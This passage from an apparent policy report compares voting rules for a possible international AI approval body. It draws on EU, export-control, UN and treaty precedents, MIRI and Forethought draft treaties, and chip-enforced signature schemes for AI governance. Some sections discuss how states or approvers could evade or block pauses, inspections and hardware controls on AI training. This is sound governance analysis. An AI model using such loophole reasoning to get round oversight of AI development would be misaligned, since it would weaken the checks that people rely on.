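Later records show no general slowdown. Commission proposals that the Council and the Parliament decide jointly took about as long to become law after May 2004 as in the previous ten years. Directives passed faster, with more than 60% of those proposed between May 2004 and the end of 2012 becoming law within two years, compared with just under 50% of the earlier ones. This gain should not be attributed to the new members, since part of it probably came from the Council and the Parliament settling more laws at an early stage.

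Legislative output followed a similar pattern. The number of regulations, which apply directly in every member state, fell from more than 1,200 in the five years to mid-1999 to around 850 in later five-year periods. Most of that fall came before the enlargement. The number of directives from the Council and the Parliament fell by about 20% after mid-2004, but the Commission issued more directives of its own.

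*Business as usual* (2008) also found that a larger membership did not significantly reduce the number of laws. Output did temporarily rise before an enlargement and fall after it, because the old members anticipated the change. A researcher who compared only the year before with the year after could mistake that fall for gridlock. An approval body might see a similar rush before it grows if developers expected the new members to be stricter.

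An early study by Sara Hagemann and Julia De Clerck-Sachsse used voting records, Council minutes and interviews with 52 officials, diplomats and outside experts. *How the EU wheels kept on turning* (2007) summarises the study as finding that fears of gridlock had proved unfounded or at least greatly exaggerated.

### Why the Council kept passing laws

In a set of EU negotiations for which experts recorded each government's position, the new members took similar positions on 79 of 115 issues, but they did not form a solid bloc against everyone else. In the 28 cases where their positions were close to one another and to existing law, the outcome still moved away from existing law 15 times. The qualified majority rule allowed the other members to outvote them or persuade them to accept a compromise.

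Opposition to laws was also scattered. From 2007 to 2015, at least one government voted no or abstained on 382 measures, and on 203 of these only one government did so. Under unanimity, that government could have blocked the measure by voting no.

The Council also relies heavily on informal consensus. *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* describes a norm under which minorities end up joining the majority. The government chairing the meeting has considerable influence over this process, and little information about the other governments' positions becomes public. A government that expects to lose gains little by voting no publicly, and it may want the other governments' help later. The possibility of a vote can therefore speed up agreement even when nobody calls one.

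This kind of informal agreement is useful for passing laws but harmful in a body whose votes are supposed to be evidence about danger. If two members who suspect that a model is unsafe vote yes once they see that seven others will, the record shows nine favourable judgements when there were only seven. An approval body that wants to use informal agreement should collect each member's assessment before anyone counts likely votes.

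The Commission also helps keep the pass rate high. It has little reason to propose a law it knows the Council will reject, and it can revise a proposal to win support. Adding members to the Council might therefore lead to fewer or weaker proposals instead of more rejections. Counts of adopted laws would miss most of this, since an ambitious climate law and a minor technical correction each count as one law. The counts also don't show how many laws the EU needed in each period.

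Hertz and Leuffen, in *Group size and formalization*, found early evidence that EU decisions became weaker after the eastern enlargement, moving closer to the status quo. This does not show that size alone was responsible, because the new members also brought different interests, and the financial crisis and later treaties changed what governments wanted from the EU.

The Council's record is strong evidence against using passage probabilities as forecasts, but weaker evidence that an AI approval body could grow as easily. Council members can usually compromise over money or deadlines, while some disagreements over a dangerous model have no useful compromise. Courts also enforce the Council's laws, so an outvoted government normally has to apply them.

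### Rules that members chose for themselves

*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren, 2022) looks beyond the EU, measuring yearly growth in the policy output of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011. It examines the effects of majority voting, the delegation of authority to international staff or bodies, and access for outside groups such as companies and campaigners. These effects depended on how organisations combined the three features. For example, access for outside groups raised output more where member states had given up more of their vetoes. Lowering a threshold may therefore achieve little if the body has no staff able to prepare decisions.

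Such comparisons have a selection problem, because organisations do not receive their voting rules at random. Blake and Payton, who found that small and security-related organisations tend to choose unanimity, argue that founders weigh their control over decisions against the organisation's ability to respond to problems. States often find it hardest to agree on the subjects where they most want control.

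Suppose members agree on 90% of easy proposals and 30% of hard ones under any voting rule. If 80% of proposals are easy in organisations that use majority rule, those organisations pass 78% of all proposals. If 20% are easy in organisations that require unanimity, those organisations pass 42%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 36 percentage points even though the voting rule had no effect.

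The bias can also make majority voting appear less effective than it is, because governments sometimes adopt it for the hardest cases, after years of deadlock. They did this in the 1980s to complete the EU's single market.

One way to reduce the problem is to follow the same body before and after its rules change. Jørgen Bølstad and James Cross did this for the EU, checking whether the trend in legislative speed changed at the Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon treaties. According to the University of Oslo's *Have the EU's reforms increased legislative efficiency?*, only one of the three treaties increased speed. Because each treaty changed several rules at once, their method measures the combined effect of those changes and cannot isolate the effect of a different voting threshold.

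### Consensus in export control

Export-control groups resemble an AI approval body more than the Council does, because their members decide which countries may receive dangerous technology. Consensus has worked very differently in two of them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates rules for selling nuclear material and equipment. Governments founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its guidelines barred most nuclear sales to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, which India had not done. The United States later agreed on a civilian nuclear deal with India that required an exemption from the group, and any one of the 45 members could have blocked the exemption.

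The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Vienna in August 2008 to consider exempting India from its export rules, but did not reach agreement. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist when the group met again in early September. The United States lobbied the doubters at a high level, and India publicly restated its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. On 6 September the group approved the exemption by consensus.

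The 45 members influenced each other's decisions. Each holdout knew that the others were giving way, and the last one would have had to answer to Washington and Delhi by itself, so a small state could have a formal veto without the political strength to use it. If each member had independently accepted a good proposal with probability 0.9, all 45 would have agreed less than 1% of the time.

People still dispute whether the exemption was a wrongful approval. Supporters argued that it would bring more of India's civilian reactors under inspection, and opponents that it rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty. The case does show that a proposal can pass by consensus even when several members have serious doubts about it. Consensus would be a poor safeguard in an AI body whose most powerful member was also the main sponsor of the model under review.

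When India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China opposed its admission, and India is still not a member. The group decides by consensus, so every member has a veto, but China's was much more useful because China could withstand pressure that smaller states could not.

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia and the United States, agree by consensus on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), which each applies through its own export laws. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, disagreement with Russia has held up many updates to the list, including controls on some quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment.

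Spain, France, Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States responded by writing similar controls into national law. In September 2024 the United States also eased licensing for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent measures. The European Commission added many of the missing items to the EU's control list in 2025. The governments could act without expelling Russia or changing the voting rule because the arrangement had never barred members from setting stricter controls than those on its common list.

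Much of the difference between these two groups comes from what happens when members fail to agree. A veto in the suppliers' group would have kept the ban on sales to India, the more cautious outcome, whereas a veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement keeps a new technology off the common list, which favors exporters. An AI charter could combine the safer parts of both by requiring joint approval for dangerous steps and letting any member impose stricter limits at home.

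When countries act separately, a company has to follow several lists that may differ in detail, and an exporter can move its business to a country that has not acted. The method works best when the few states that make the goods act together. A group of countries that don't make chipmaking equipment could adopt an identical rule, but it would block almost no exports.

### The autonomous weapons talks

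The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. For more than ten years, they have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with limited or no human control.

The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. At a review conference in Geneva in November, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says those three were the main obstacle and that they objected chiefly to making the result legally binding.

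Early on 21 November the parties settled on a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged its limits. The ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

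ABC Color says that the parties agreed to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press says that they failed to do so. Both describe the same text, which starts work on an instrument but postpones the question the parties disagreed on. Consensus often produces such texts, because members can agree on the words without agreeing on what should follow.

If the supporters were all parties to the convention, they would have won their mandate under a two-thirds rule, which requires 86 of 128 votes. But they could not have made the three opponents join the resulting treaty. Under the compromise, all three remain in a process that might produce something they accept, but development continues in the meantime. Delay does the opponents little harm, so they have less reason to compromise than the states that want a ban.

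The consensus rule also blocked business unrelated to the main dispute. Anews reports that procedural disagreements prevented the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention. An AI body could face the same problem if its charter required consensus to set an agenda or receive an inspection report. One member with a grievance could then stop the body from learning about dangers as well as from acting on them.

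### Majority votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has 193 members and usually decides by a majority of those voting yes or no. States have passed several texts on AI there that could not have gained everyone's consent.

| Text or decision | Yes | No | Abstentions | Yes votes as a share of all 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | 61% |
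| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | 87% |
| Appointment of the scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| Committee vote on Russia's AI draft, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 | 41% |

The figures for the two military texts come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The first text demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It won 93% of the votes cast for or against. But the nine states that opposed it included six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Almost all the states in favour had no nuclear command system.

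The second text, on military AI more generally, won the largest majority in the table. It asked for much less, and its main result was a round of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea still voted against it. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the Assembly went further on autonomous weapons and called for negotiations on an instrument. A month later, they got only the compromise at the conference in Geneva, where three opponents could withhold consent.

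Support for the scientific panel changed while the Assembly's membership stayed the same. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly created the 40-member panel and a global dialogue on AI governance by consensus in August 2025. AP (2026) reported that when the Assembly voted on the panel's members six months later, the United States and Paraguay voted no, while America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

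In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft supporting the same panel and dialogue. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft also opposed the concentration of AI in a few companies and states, called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses. Western governments, many of which had backed the panel in February, voted against the draft. 72news (2026), citing the Russian state news agency TASS, lists Brazil, India and China among the supporters.

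Reports agree that there were 79 votes for and 57 against, but differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives 42, and EconoTimes, whose figure appeared earlier, gives 47. The difference does not change whether the draft passes under any of the rules compared earlier. The draft still needed a vote by the full Assembly in December.

*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) slightly overstates the result by taking it as a sign that an earlier consensus on AI has fractured, because the texts and their sponsors differed. In March 2024, the Assembly passed a resolution led by the United States without a vote, and more than 120 countries sponsored it. A government can support safe AI in an American text, approve a panel of experts and then reject a Russian text about technology sharing without changing its views. For an approval body, the framing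 of a proposal may therefore affect the vote as much as the number of members does.

The two largest AI powers disagree more widely. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American representative opposed global management of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation on safety, the Russian outlet CNews (2026) reported. Neither a lower threshold nor adding or removing a few smaller states would settle that dispute.

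### What a majority can do without the leading states

A majority can create an institution that does not need its opponents' help. The panel exists, and two Americans sit on it even though their government voted against the list of members. Opponents can use or ignore its findings. If its work is good, a state that rejected the panel might still rely on its reports, because reading them does not require giving up any authority.

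Stopping a step is harder, because General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations and a state that votes no can carry on as before. Even if an approval body had a binding charter, a majority without frontier developers would need the few members that had them to comply, and the earlier models of self-enforcement suggest that those members would often prefer to leave.

States that lose patience with consensus can write their own treaty. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines, after the parties to the conventional weapons convention had agreed only to restrict them. Most countries joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia has laid these mines widely in Ukraine. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

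Supporters argue that these treaties change what people consider acceptable, even in countries that refuse to sign. This can take decades, and it works better for weapons that soldiers can do without than for those that governments consider vital. A developer that expects to have a decisive model within two years is unlikely to feel much pressure from changing norms before then.

The 118 states that voted for human control of nuclear command systems could only request it. Far fewer governments bypassed the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they included major makers of the equipment they wanted to control, and six such states could restrict sales immediately. A majority in an AI body would have similar power to those six if its members controlled the chips, data centres or markets needed by a developer that had been refused approval.

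## Decision rules proposed for AI bodies and ways to limit the veto

States that control leading developers, chips or data centres can usually insist on a veto as a condition of joining. Most proposals for AI bodies that specify a voting rule allow a veto but limit who holds it, how long it lasts or which decisions it covers, to reduce the risk that a single veto stops everything.

### A small council over a wide membership

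Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement open to every state but governed by an executive council of two members, the United States and China. The council would make new decisions by consensus, so a proposed change would fail if the two disagreed. Either country could also veto decisions by the technical body that would run the agreement from day to day.

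The draft has a separate rule for training runs and bans any that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations. A run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site both approve it in writing. If the inspectors judged as well as the nine members in the first section, they would approve 81% of safe runs and 9% of harmful ones. Two inspectors wouldn't catch many mistakes, so the draft depends mainly on its ban on larger runs.

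Other states can join without slowing these votes, because they take no part in them. Similarly, the UN has grown from 51 members to 193, but its Security Council has grown only once, from 11 seats to 15 in 1965, and five members still hold vetoes. Scher and colleagues instead compare their council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members, usually decides by majority and has no vetoes.

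In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the computing limits or the boundaries of banned research without first asking the council. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so a state that opposed a tighter limit would only have to withhold its consent until then. According to the commentary on the draft, such decisions are subject to a veto by any council member. The text doesn't specify whether a veto could end the change before the 30 days are up, or whether the director-general could reissue a change that had lapsed.

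The vetoes also apply to decisions where they seem out of place. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows that a model in training has worrying capabilities. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the state whose developer has to stop could apparently lift the pause alone. The council also has to approve "challenge inspections", which check a suspected violation at short notice. Unless the detailed inspection rules override this, either state could block an inspection of itself.

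The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member executive council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state under suspicion may vote. An AI agreement could use the same default and voting exclusion for inspections and pauses, and keep its vetoes for everything else.

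A related draft treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article XIV, the technical secretariat needs only a majority of the executive council to change definitions and methods. A majority of a two-member council is both members, so the two drafts' voting rules differ in effect only once a third state joins. If each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a technical change, adding the third member would lower the chance of approval from 81% to 73% under consensus but raise it to 97% under a simple majority.

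Majority rule also makes it easier to loosen the limits. If each of five members supported a dangerous relaxation with probability 0.3, it would pass 16% of the time by majority and 0.2% of the time by consensus. A council could therefore tighten definitions by majority and require consensus to relax them. Changing the treaty's voting procedures already requires a full amendment.

Both drafts go far beyond current diplomacy. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Joint approval of training runs would be a very large step for the two governments.

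### Signatures that the chips require

A council depends on its members to carry out its decisions. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips that would do part of this automatically. A tamper-resistant processor on each chip would enforce a set of rules and accept new ones only if they carried the right cryptographic signatures. In their main version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and every approver must sign each update. Smaller states could share one approver.

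With this design, a veto usually protects the less cautious side. Chips keep running under the current rules until everyone signs new ones, so the most risk-tolerant approver decides how strict the rules can become. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger set of approvers to protect better against political abuse, but also to include someone more tolerant of risk and to take longer to agree.

Their alternative is *k*-of-*n* voting, possibly with more votes for larger states and some for multinational companies. They think a major state would still insist on enough votes to block an update on its own. Otherwise, the other members could write rules that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology.

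The paper puts this blocking share at *n* − *k* votes, which is one too few. If an update needs 67 votes out of 100, a state needs 34 to block it, because with 33 against, the other 67 could still pass it.

To make sure owners install updates, each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, perhaps a month at first, and a chip without a new set would lock down. This gives every approver a second, much stronger veto. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign any new set and leave its rivals with hardware that didn't work.

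Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules. If an extension needs *m* of *n* signatures, then *n* − *m* + 1 approvers can hold the system hostage by refusing to sign. But *m* approvers can cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. Raising *m* makes this cheating harder, but it also lets a smaller group hold the system hostage.

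| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to cheat | Approvers needed to hold the system hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A larger membership helps here, at least for extensions. With three approvers, any two can threaten the third, but with nine it takes five. New rules become harder to pass as the body grows, because they still need every member's signature.

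During a dispute, chips could also fall back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of locking down. Ordinary uses would continue, but research on more powerful models would stop. States might then accept *k*-of-*n* voting more readily, although Aarne and Petrie think major states would still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also warn that the fallback would be very hard to build into early chips.

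The internet's address system has used threshold signatures for years. Its most important signing key is kept in secure hardware at two sites, and no one can use it at either site unless at least three of seven appointed officers attend. The signatures expire, so the officers meet every few months to produce new ones. When the pandemic made travel difficult in April 2020, they produced about nine months of signatures at once instead of the usual three. This system is a good precedent for the mechanism of shared approval but a weaker one for the politics, because the officers check that everyone follows the procedure and do not represent rival governments.

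### Votes in proportion to investment

Governments can also agree in advance how much each country's vote counts. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively proposes a jointly owned project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with votes in proportion to each country's stake. Members would stop their own frontier training and need the project's approval for any training run above $10^{27}$ calculations, so these runs would again be prohibited by default.

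The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity but not vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The other members together hold 48% of the votes, so nothing could pass without US support. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, need two thirds of the votes. The list of major decisions does not include approving a training run, so on this wording the United States could approve one alone.

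The supermajority is also weaker than it looks. All nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. And if companies buy a share *x* of the equity, their stake carries no votes, so the American share of the votes that remain is

$$\frac{52}{100-x}$$

with *x* in percent. Once *x* reaches 22, this is two thirds. The same would happen at the start, before investors had bought any of the final 23%, since the United States would then hold 52 of the 77 points issued, or 67.5%. It could make every major decision alone.

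The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the support of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty text in the appendix omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Whether American allies have a real check depends on which version is adopted. The drafters could also measure the two thirds against all equity, including non-voting stakes.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the precedent. Western governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system, and weighted votes by expected use. The United States began with 60.1%. As countries joined, each founder's share fell in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, and the United States had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. (A proportional cut of 17% would take 60.1% to 49.9%, so one of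 these figures may be slightly off, or the guarantee was a separate rule.)

For 14 kinds of important decision, Intelsat needed the American votes and another 12.5%. For some, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5% dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so European members could delay a budget for 60 days but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

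If the number of votes required falls over time, a veto can become only a delay. This suits budgets and safety fixes, where doing nothing causes more harm each week, but it suits approvals badly because a developer could wait for the easier vote. For example, if nine judges needed seven votes at first and six after 60 days, the share of harmful systems that passed a ballot would rise from 0.4% to 2.5% with no new evidence.

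Investment is also a questionable basis for weighting votes on danger. The earlier models give extra weight to members who judge more accurately. Large investors may have better laboratories, but they also earn the most from a release. Intelsat's members mainly risked money and service quality, so votes based on use matched what each had at stake. A dangerous AI system, however, would also put people in countries with no equity at risk.

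Intelsat's founders expected to renegotiate, and from 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought's proposed arrangements would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. By then the leading country might be so far ahead that it had no reason to give up votes. The allies would do better to write the later vote shares into the original treaty.

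Existing alliances don't closely match the proposed founders either. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA lists Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia among them, but not Canada, New Zealand, Germany or the Netherlands. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field. That response makes Forethought's hope that China might join later look optimistic.

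### A majority in each class of member

Forethought's founder condition is an example of what the forum post *lit review of some international organisations*, following Zamora (1980), calls concurrent majorities, where a proposal has to win a special majority in each of several blocs.

The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer has the best-known version. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all parties, including those that voted no. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, the change needs support from two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

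The parties changed this rule as their number grew. The original 1987 text required two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. This requirement favoured industrial countries. The parties adopted the two-class version in 1990, when they wanted large developing countries to join. Developing countries now make up about three quarters of the 198 parties, so without the class rule they could reach two thirds on their own.

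An AI body could put states with frontier developers in one class and all other states in the other. With three developer states, a proposal would need the votes of at least two of them, so any two could block it but one could not. With only two developer states, it would need both votes, so each could veto it. The rule therefore does not limit the vetoes of the United States and China as long as they are the only two states that matter in the first class.

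Compte and Jehiel's search model suggests why requiring a majority in each class can still work as membership grows. In a large class, personal differences mostly cancel out, and the class accepts or refuses much as a single member would. Two large classes then behave roughly like two members who must both agree. If each class independently finds half of all proposals better than average for itself, both do so for a quarter of them. With a new proposal every three months, the average wait is a year, compared with 128 years for nine separate members who must all find a proposal better than average.

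Adding members to a class leaves that wait about the same, but adding a third class doubles it. Drafters who want to include companies or civil society groups should be careful about giving each its own majority requirement. The calculation extends Compte and Jehiel's model beyond the single large group they study, and it assumes that members of a class don't share an objection that the other class can't answer.

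The class definitions are a weak point. A country might gain a frontier developer after joining and would then have to change class, perhaps expanding a two-member class to three and ending the two original members' vetoes. Those members would have a strong reason to deny that the newcomer qualified. A charter could reduce such disputes by basing the class on a measurable criterion, such as the computing power that a state's developers used for training in the past year.

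### Letting silence decide

Besides changing how many votes a proposal needs, as the devices so far do, drafters can change whether a member's silence counts as acceptance. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for ships, made this change in 1974. Governments had adopted amendments to the previous safety convention several times from 1966 onwards, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

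Under the 1974 convention, governments adopt a technical amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The amendment then takes effect after a set period unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A government that is busy or slow no longer holds up the rest. Because the thresholds are fractions, they adjust automatically when countries join.

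*Look to the Skies* recommends aviation as a model for AI governance. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.

Among the AI drafts, *Article XIV* counts silence as acceptance for some treaty amendments. An amendment normally needs acceptance by every party, but if the executive council recommends it, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This reduces delays caused by slow governments, but any one of them can still veto the amendment. If each government independently objects with probability 0.02, an amendment passes 46% of the time with 38 parties and 2% of the time with 193. A rule like the maritime one, which requires a third of the parties to block an amendment, would suit a wide membership much better.

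Counting silence as consent is dangerous when voting to approve a model. Suppose nine members are as accurate as before, but each is silent a third of the time. Requiring seven yes votes is the same as passing a model unless three members object if everyone votes, but the two rules produce very different results when some members are silent.

| Rule | Safe models approved | Harmful models approved |
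|---|---|---|
| Either rule, everyone votes | 95% | 0.4% |
| Seven yes votes required, a third silent | 23% | 0.03% |
| Passes unless three object, a third silent | 98% | 13% |

The same arithmetic supports reversing the default for halts, so that a model stays halted until seven members vote to restart it. Not voting then has the same effect as voting against a restart. On each ballot, the members would restart only 0.03% of harmful models, but also only 23% of safe ones. A body using this rule would need to make its members attend, or safe services would stay down because a third of the delegates hadn't read the file.

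The World Trade Organization goes further in trade disputes, where members adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against it. Before 1995, adopting a ruling took consensus, so a government that lost a case could block it. Now the winner would have to join the consensus against the ruling, so rulings are almost never rejected. The equivalent for AI would be a stop order from inspectors that stands unless every member votes to lift it. Any member could then keep a safe model shut down, so the order should expire after a few weeks unless a majority renews it.

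A member can also regain its veto by blocking appointments, as happened in the trade system. Governments appoint the judges who hear appeals by ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that loses can now file an appeal that the court cannot hear, and the ruling never takes effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness, since the council appoints the director-general by consensus. One member could disable the emergency powers by blocking the appointment. The charter should let the current director-general, or a deputy, stay on until the council agrees on a successor.

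The maritime rule would need one change for AI, because a government that objects in time does not have to apply the amendment, even if it takes effect for everyone else. For a halt, the objector would most likely be the developer's home state, whose compliance matters most. Counting silence as acceptance also doesn't help if governments won't adopt the text in the first place. In October 2025, they met to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships and instead voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

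*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development above a computing threshold if it found the risks unacceptable. The proposal does not reverse the default for the vote. As with the halts discussed earlier, the network would need a low voting threshold, because under unanimity it would seldom act.

### Rival developers as voters

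OpenAI and its investor Microsoft created a small version of an approval body, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews major releases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model, but later confirmed that it had.

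Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it learned of the test. No voting threshold would have helped, because the company running the service could start it without waiting for the vote. It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews releases. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under commitments the company made to two American states in October 2025, but no other company has a vote on that committee.

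Direct rivals have more reason to misuse their votes than Microsoft and OpenAI did, because those two were partners with a shared interest in the product. Suppose nine developers vote on each model and seven must approve its release. If the developer that submits the model may not vote and two competitors always refuse, only six votes remain and nothing can pass. If the developer votes for its own model and the two competitors still refuse, the other six must all agree, which they would do for 53% of safe models.

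Letting the developer vote on its own model allows more harmful models to pass when its rivals vote honestly. If the developer always votes yes, approval requires only six of the other eight votes, and the share of harmful models that pass rises from 0.4% to 1.1%. Companies could also trade approvals, each voting yes on the other's model. Those votes would look like agreement about safety but provide almost no information about it.

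Much of this is suspect under competition law. In the United States and the European Union, competitors generally may not agree to limit what they sell or when they sell it, and a vote to delay a rival's product can look like such an agreement. To vote sensibly, members would also need to see each other's unreleased capabilities and launch dates, which competitors are normally wary of sharing.

Companies can swing such a vote by recruiting new members. In 1980, a private association that wrote the model electrical code for the United States was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in walls. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel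 company was not immune from competition law merely because governments often adopted the code.

The steel makers argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard, which shows how hard it can be to tell a safety objection from a commercial one. Their method worked because membership was open and new members could vote immediately. An approval body of developers would need the waiting period for new members discussed earlier, even if every newcomer claimed to care only about safety.

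Government backing can reduce the legal risk, but official status may not be enough to protect a body run by competitors. North Carolina's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people active in the market is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. A body of AI developers would have a stronger claim to immunity if a regulator had to review its decisions than if it only reported to the regulator.

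Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* lists an August 2026 article by Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane on antitrust uncertainty and AI security collaboration, which includes a targeted bipartisan proposal. An antitrust exemption that lets companies share security information would not necessarily let them vote on each other's releases, because such votes restrict competition much more directly.

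The simplest precaution is to take the votes away from the companies. Each developer could help pay for an independent panel and nominate experts without controlling them, and the panel could tell the other developers only whether a model had passed. This protects commercial secrets and makes it harder to trade votes. But the people who know most about frontier models would advise the panel instead of deciding.

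### What the EU's regulators vote on

The EU's AI Act creates several regulatory bodies but does not require a joint vote before a frontier model goes on sale. The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states, who adopt its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes. The European Commission's AI Office attends without voting. The board advises the Commission and helps countries apply the law consistently, but it does not license models.

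A separate scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a risk across the EU. The act leaves the detailed alert procedure to the Commission, which also decides whether to investigate. After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

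By default, therefore, a model stays on sale until the Commission acts. National governments can't veto a withdrawal through the board, and a new member state would add an adviser but no vote that the Commission has to win. This is fast, but it leaves the decision to one institution that also wants Europe to have a competitive AI industry. The panel's alerts are a useful check on the Commission, and a low threshold for sending them would do little harm because an alert only starts an inquiry.

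### Proposals without a joint vote

Much of the diplomacy of late 2026 is about whether to create an AI institution at all. The political leaders' September call, described earlier, sets no threshold for approving models. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency by late October. *Look to the Skies* describes a declaration, led by Finland and Norway and backed by more than 30 countries, that leaves open whether a new institution is needed.

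The commentary that PYMNTS summarises suggests that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits, which could work without a joint ballot. If five markets judged separately and each admitted 90% of safe models, a safe model would get into all five 59% of the time, the same as its chance of passing a unanimous vote of five members. But a mistaken refusal would keep the model out of one market instead of all five. The method can protect customers, but it can't stop a developer from training a dangerous model or using it in its home country.

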